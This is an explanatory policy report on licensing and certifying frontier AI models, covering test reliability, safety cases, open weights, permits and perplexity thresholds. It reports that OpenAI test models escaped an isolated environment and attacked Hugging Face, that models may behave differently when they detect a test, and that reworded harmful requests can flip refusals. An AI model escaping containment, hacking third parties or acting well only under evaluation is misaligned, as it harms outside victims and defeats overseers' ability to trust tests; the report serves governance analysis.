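- Nobody understands the possible harms well enough to put reliable probabilities on them.
- The harms can spread. A criminal can use a model to attack a hospital that has never used it, so a trial on the model's users would miss the victims.
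- One company may train the model, a second adapt it and a third offer it to the public.

They leave open the possibility of approval, and expect better tests and experience with other AI rules to help. Under most alternatives to a single licence for the whole model, the government would instead approve a particular use, a safety argument, a training run or a deployment for a limited time.

### Approving uses or companies

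Because a general-purpose model has no fixed use, the simplest answer is to approve particular uses, as the FDA does. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) also favours tests tied to a particular use and place, which regulators would repeat regularly and affected people could contest.

In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025) propose two tiers. In high-risk uses such as diagnosis, a human expert would stay involved and auditors would check the system's real outputs. Lower-risk uses, such as summarising documents, would need only clear warnings. Regulators would not have to follow every change inside a model, but the scheme only works for people who intend to obey the law, since a criminal who wants to use a model against a hospital will not apply for permission.

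*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests regulating the developer instead of the model, because developers update their models almost every week. The rules could then cover a company's research practices and all of its models, including those it uses only internally. But approval of a company has the same limit as an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, because a company with good procedures can still release a dangerous model.

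### How far to trust the test scores

Approval also needs reliable evidence about the model. Levy and Perl argue that test scores do not provide it. They report that leading language models switch between refusing and answering harmful requests 5% to 20% of the time after small changes of wording, a figure from a study Perl co-wrote with Stanovsky and others.

The researchers took 160 harmful requests in 16 categories from an existing safety test. Software wrote 20 versions of each, changing details such as capital letters and the layout of the instructions but not the meaning. They gave every version to 11 models, and another language model judged whether each of the 35,200 answers was a proper refusal. For most models, the safety score differed by at least five percentage points between the best and worst wordings. The largest gap was 20 points, for Mixtral 8x7B.

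Levy and Perl describe this result inaccurately in two ways. The study tested models with roughly 7 to 70 billion parameters, not the leading ones, so it doesn't show how stable today's best models are. The 5% to 20% is also a gap between average scores, not the share of requests to which a model changed its answer. That share could be higher, because changes in opposite directions cancel out in an average.

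China's standard requires a model to refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse. A model that refused 97% of them when they were worded one way and 92% when they were worded another would pass or fail depending on which wording the assessor used.

The obvious remedy is to test many wordings and count the worst result. The study shows that this takes little work, since software produced the wordings and judged the answers. It would make the certificate more reliable for ordinary users, but would help less with people who search for a wording that works. If each new wording had an independent 2% chance of producing a harmful answer, someone who tried 20 would succeed about a third of the time.

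Stanovsky and colleagues also make a deeper objection. Engineers understand the physical causes of crash injuries, so a car that protects its passengers at 100 km/h should also protect them at lower speeds. Nobody has a comparable theory of why a language model refuses one request and answers another. The FDA does approve some drugs whose workings nobody fully understands, which partly answers the objection. But a drug trial can recruit patients like those who will take the drug, while nobody can draw a representative sample of everything that future users will ask a general-purpose model to do.

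*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) adds that a test loses its value when most models get nearly full marks, when the questions have leaked into the training data, or when a developer designs the test to suit its own model. A regulator could reduce these problems by writing its own questions, keeping them secret and replacing them often.

Models can also behave differently when they detect a test, so a model that behaves well under evaluation may not do so in real use. The best response is to keep checking after release and to rely partly on safeguards outside the model, such as limits on the systems it can access.

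### Safety cases for frontier models

A safety case can combine test scores with other evidence. For a model that is good at hacking, the developer might claim that criminals cannot get past its safeguards, that staff would notice an attack within an hour, and that the company could then cut off the attacker. A reviewer could accept the first claim and reject the second.

California requires safety cases for driverless cars, but no requirement for frontier models is as strict. The closest equivalent is the model report under the EU's code of practice, which the AI Office does not have to approve. In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that developers should establish shared norms for evaluating the next generation of models and challenging their safety cases (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). The industry therefore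 still has no agreed way of deciding whether a safety case is good enough.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) considers a promise to write a viable safety case easier to game than a numerical limit. That is a fair criticism if the developer also decides what "viable" means. An outside reviewer who could reject the case would help, but the reviewer would need to know the model well. The FAA had the power to refuse certification of the 737 MAX but did not know enough about the plane to use that power properly.

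### Harm before launch

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI had been measuring their hacking skills in an isolated environment with limited internet access, but the models reached the open internet and attacked Hugging Face to get help with the test (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). Hugging Face had reported the previous week that an autonomous AI agent had carried out the whole attack, and suspected that the agent came from a leading AI company.

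One of the models was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI launched that month. The other was more capable and had not been released. Some proposals would therefore require a check earlier in development.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests introducing an approval requirement in steps. Developers would first have to tell the government about planned training runs. Later they would also have to submit a risk assessment, perhaps as a safety case, covering expected capabilities, security measures and testing plans. Eventually they might need permission, as companies already do for rocket launches and some dangerous biological experiments. A large training run takes months to plan, so a review during planning might add little delay.

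The drawback of a review before training is that there is no model to test yet. Developers can forecast roughly how strong a model will be in general, but Pachocki admits he doesn't know which new abilities the next models will have. The review could check the developer's security and test plans, but not whether the model will be good at hacking.

A second required approval before internal use, like the one in the SAFE AI Act, would provide better evidence, but reviewers would also have to approve the test environment before the developer ran its most dangerous tests. Mark and Scher draw a similar lesson from nuclear power, where a company needs one permit to build a reactor and another to operate it. The company must also include features that contain accidents.

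No country covered here requires permission to train a model. The closest existing rule is the EU's requirement that providers notify the Commission of models that reach its computation threshold.

### Published weights

In June 2026, Anthropic had to withdraw its Fable 5 and Mythos models because of fears that they would help hackers, as Fatimah reports.

A developer cannot withdraw model weights once they are published. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that the developer also cannot observe incidents involving them. Monitoring and incident reports would therefore reveal little about how people use the model.

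The best response is to release models in stages, with the weights published last. OpenAI did something like this voluntarily in 2019, when it published increasingly large versions of GPT-2 over about nine months. A law could require a developer to offer a model through its own servers for six months, and report what happened, before publishing the weights.

This would catch some problems, but six months without incident would not show that the weights were safe to publish. People who have the weights can remove the safeguards, so the developer would also have to test the model without them. Researchers and small companies that depend on open models would have to wait as well.

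### Permits that expire

*AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes a permit that covers one system for one use in one jurisdiction. The permit would expire on a set date, and the authority could suspend or revoke it after a serious incident or an unapproved change. An assessor would score the system from 0 to 100 on five dimensions: risk, alignment with its intended goals, effects on third parties, human control, and the quality of its records. Each score would have to reach a minimum set for that use.

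Suppose a hospital wants a general-purpose model to draft discharge letters, and the model must score at least 75 on each of five dimensions. It scores 90, 88, 85 and 82 on four of them but only 70 on human control. The hospital does not get a permit, although the average is 83. Setting a minimum for each dimension prevents a good score on one from hiding a bad score on another.

However, the formula needs a correction. Saparning defines the risk score as expected harm, so a more dangerous system would pass more easily under a rule that requires high scores. The score for harm to third parties has the same problem, so both scales would have to be reversed.

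The proposal also relies heavily on digital fingerprints, which show whether anyone has altered a document since the assessment, but not whether the document was true. Boeing's safety assessment of the 737 MAX could have passed such a check while describing a weaker version of the software than the one installed.

Saparning reports no trial of the system. The best evidence for revocable permits comes from California, which suspended Cruise's driverless cars and barred Waymo's from freeways. But the state was restricting a narrow service and could see the cars on its roads. A permit for a general-purpose model would work best for identifiable users, such as hospitals and banks. It could cover a hospital even if the hospital runs a published model on its own computers, but it would not stop criminals from running that model on theirs.

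### What a threshold should measure

Any certification requirement for frontier models also needs a rule for deciding which models it covers. Most current laws use the amount of computation in training. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), Pachocki proposed using perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text.

A language model gives each possible next token a probability. If the tokens that actually come next had probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

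perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*).

If a model gives the four words in "Nurses often work nights" probabilities of 1/8, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, their product is 1/256, so the perplexity is 256^(1/4) = 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words each time. A model that predicted every word with certainty would have a perplexity of 1. Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, called log-perplexity or loss, which is about 1.39 here.

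Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that they would not cross until they had reached a specified milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman took up the idea of limits in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want to restrict how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, with safeguards before each increase.

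Perplexity has an advantage over computation as a measure of a model's ability. If a developer trains an equally good model with a tenth of the computation, the model may fall below a computation threshold but will still have a low perplexity. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that perplexity has remained useful while many other tests have become obsolete.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed OpenAI's figures for 13 models and found that log-perplexity, which falls as models improve, dropped by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Pachocki expects major new abilities when log-perplexity reaches 0.68 to 0.70, a perplexity of about 2. OpenAI's models would cross that range in about seven weeks at the recent rate, or 11 months at the earlier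 one. If developers set the limit slightly too low, they would have little time to notice the mistake.

Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published the company's figures and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Kaplan also argued that it would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which a model learns to solve problems and follow instructions. Perplexity measures only the first stage, pretraining.

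Two OpenAI models support Kaplan's first point. GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 149, and Lorica attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. A limit on perplexity alone would not have distinguished between them. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) raised a similar concern about laws that assume progress comes mainly from larger pretraining runs. OpenAI's recent figures show that pretraining is still improving, but o3 shows why a threshold should not depend on it alone.

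Companies also divide text into tokens differently. Suppose another developer's model splits the sentence about nurses into eight tokens and gives the whole sentence the same probability, 1/256. Its perplexity is 256^(1/8) = 2, half the first model's, although it predicted the sentence no better. According to Davidmanheim, Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so a simple comparison would make them look closer to any limit. Measuring perplexity per character would solve this, but the developers would also need to use the same text, and OpenAI used its own private code.

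Gaming is harder to prevent. Larsen and colleagues observe that a developer could surely build a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. It would predict ordinary text badly wherever a Z appeared. If one token in a hundred contained a Z and the model gave each such token a probability of one in a billion, its log-perplexity would rise by about 0.2, enough to hide more than a year of progress at the recent rate.

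Larsen and colleagues conclude that a perplexity limit would be good but weaker than other ways to slow development, and could form part of a larger system. The limit seems better suited to deciding when a model needs closer examination than to deciding whether it may be released. Two models with the same perplexity can have very different safeguards, which also affect a hospital's safety. So far, the limit is only a proposal for developers to adopt voluntarily.

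### Whether a regulator could keep up

A regulator without enough staff may miss its deadlines. OpenAI's June 2026 plan for compulsory federal testing would let a developer release its model if the regulator missed a deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests tying the testers' funding to the number of evaluations.

The June draft bill in the House implied about $100 million a year for the federal testing centre, CAISI. Whether that is enough depends largely on how often a model needs a new evaluation. If five developers each released four major models a year, and each evaluation took ten people six weeks, the work would take 1,200 person-weeks, or about 26 full-time staff. At $500,000 each, they would cost $13 million a year. If every weekly update needed the same evaluation, CAISI would need about 340 people, at a cost of $170 million a year.

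Money alone may not be enough, because the people who can do this work are scarce and AI companies pay them well. CAISI would probably have to hire from the companies it tests, and some of its staff would want to return to them. The institute therefore recommends conflict-of-interest rules and waiting periods between jobs. It also notes that no tests exist yet for some of the most serious risks, such as losing control of a model.

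Writing the rules could take even longer than hiring the staff. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and four years later the definition of a reportable incident was still not settled. Mark and Scher regard slow rulemaking as the largest legal obstacle to approval in the United States. They think a licensing system would probably survive a free-speech challenge, but only Congress can create one. An agency that skipped public consultation could act faster, but the companies with the most expertise might then have even more influence over its rules.

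### Delay and market concentration

There is little direct evidence of how long approval would delay a launch. OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 at the US government's request because of national security concerns, according to Fatimah, and launched it in July. This shows that a government can delay a release without a licensing law, but not whether the delay prevented any harm.

How much a review's delay matters depends on how often developers replace their models. If a developer releases three models a year, a 30-day review takes up about a quarter of the time between releases, and users wait a month longer for each model's improvements. But if the model is good at finding software flaws, hospitals could use that month to fix flaws in their own software, provided the developer gives them early access or tells them what it has found.

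Approval may also favour large companies. A $5 million evaluation would cost a developer with $2 billion in annual revenue 0.25% of that revenue, but it would cost one with $50 million 10%. The Institute for Security and Technology compares such requirements to a tollbooth for start-ups trying to build a frontier model. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* predicts that a fixed computation threshold will cover more and more small firms as training gets cheaper, which would make the problem worse.

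Whoever issues the certificates could gain market power too. Saparning predicts that deployment permits would create "regulatory lock-in" and "economic rents" (profits from controlling access to the market), and presents this as a strategic advantage. Hospitals and other customers would bear the cost, which is a good reason to have a public body issue the permits.

A law could exempt small developers, as California does for its heavier duties, but a small company can also build a dangerous model. Charging fees in proportion to revenue would address the cost to small developers without exempting them. China's experience suggests that requiring approval for the underlying models need not keep small companies from launching apps, since many apps there need only a registration. But those companies depend on a developer whose model has already been approved.
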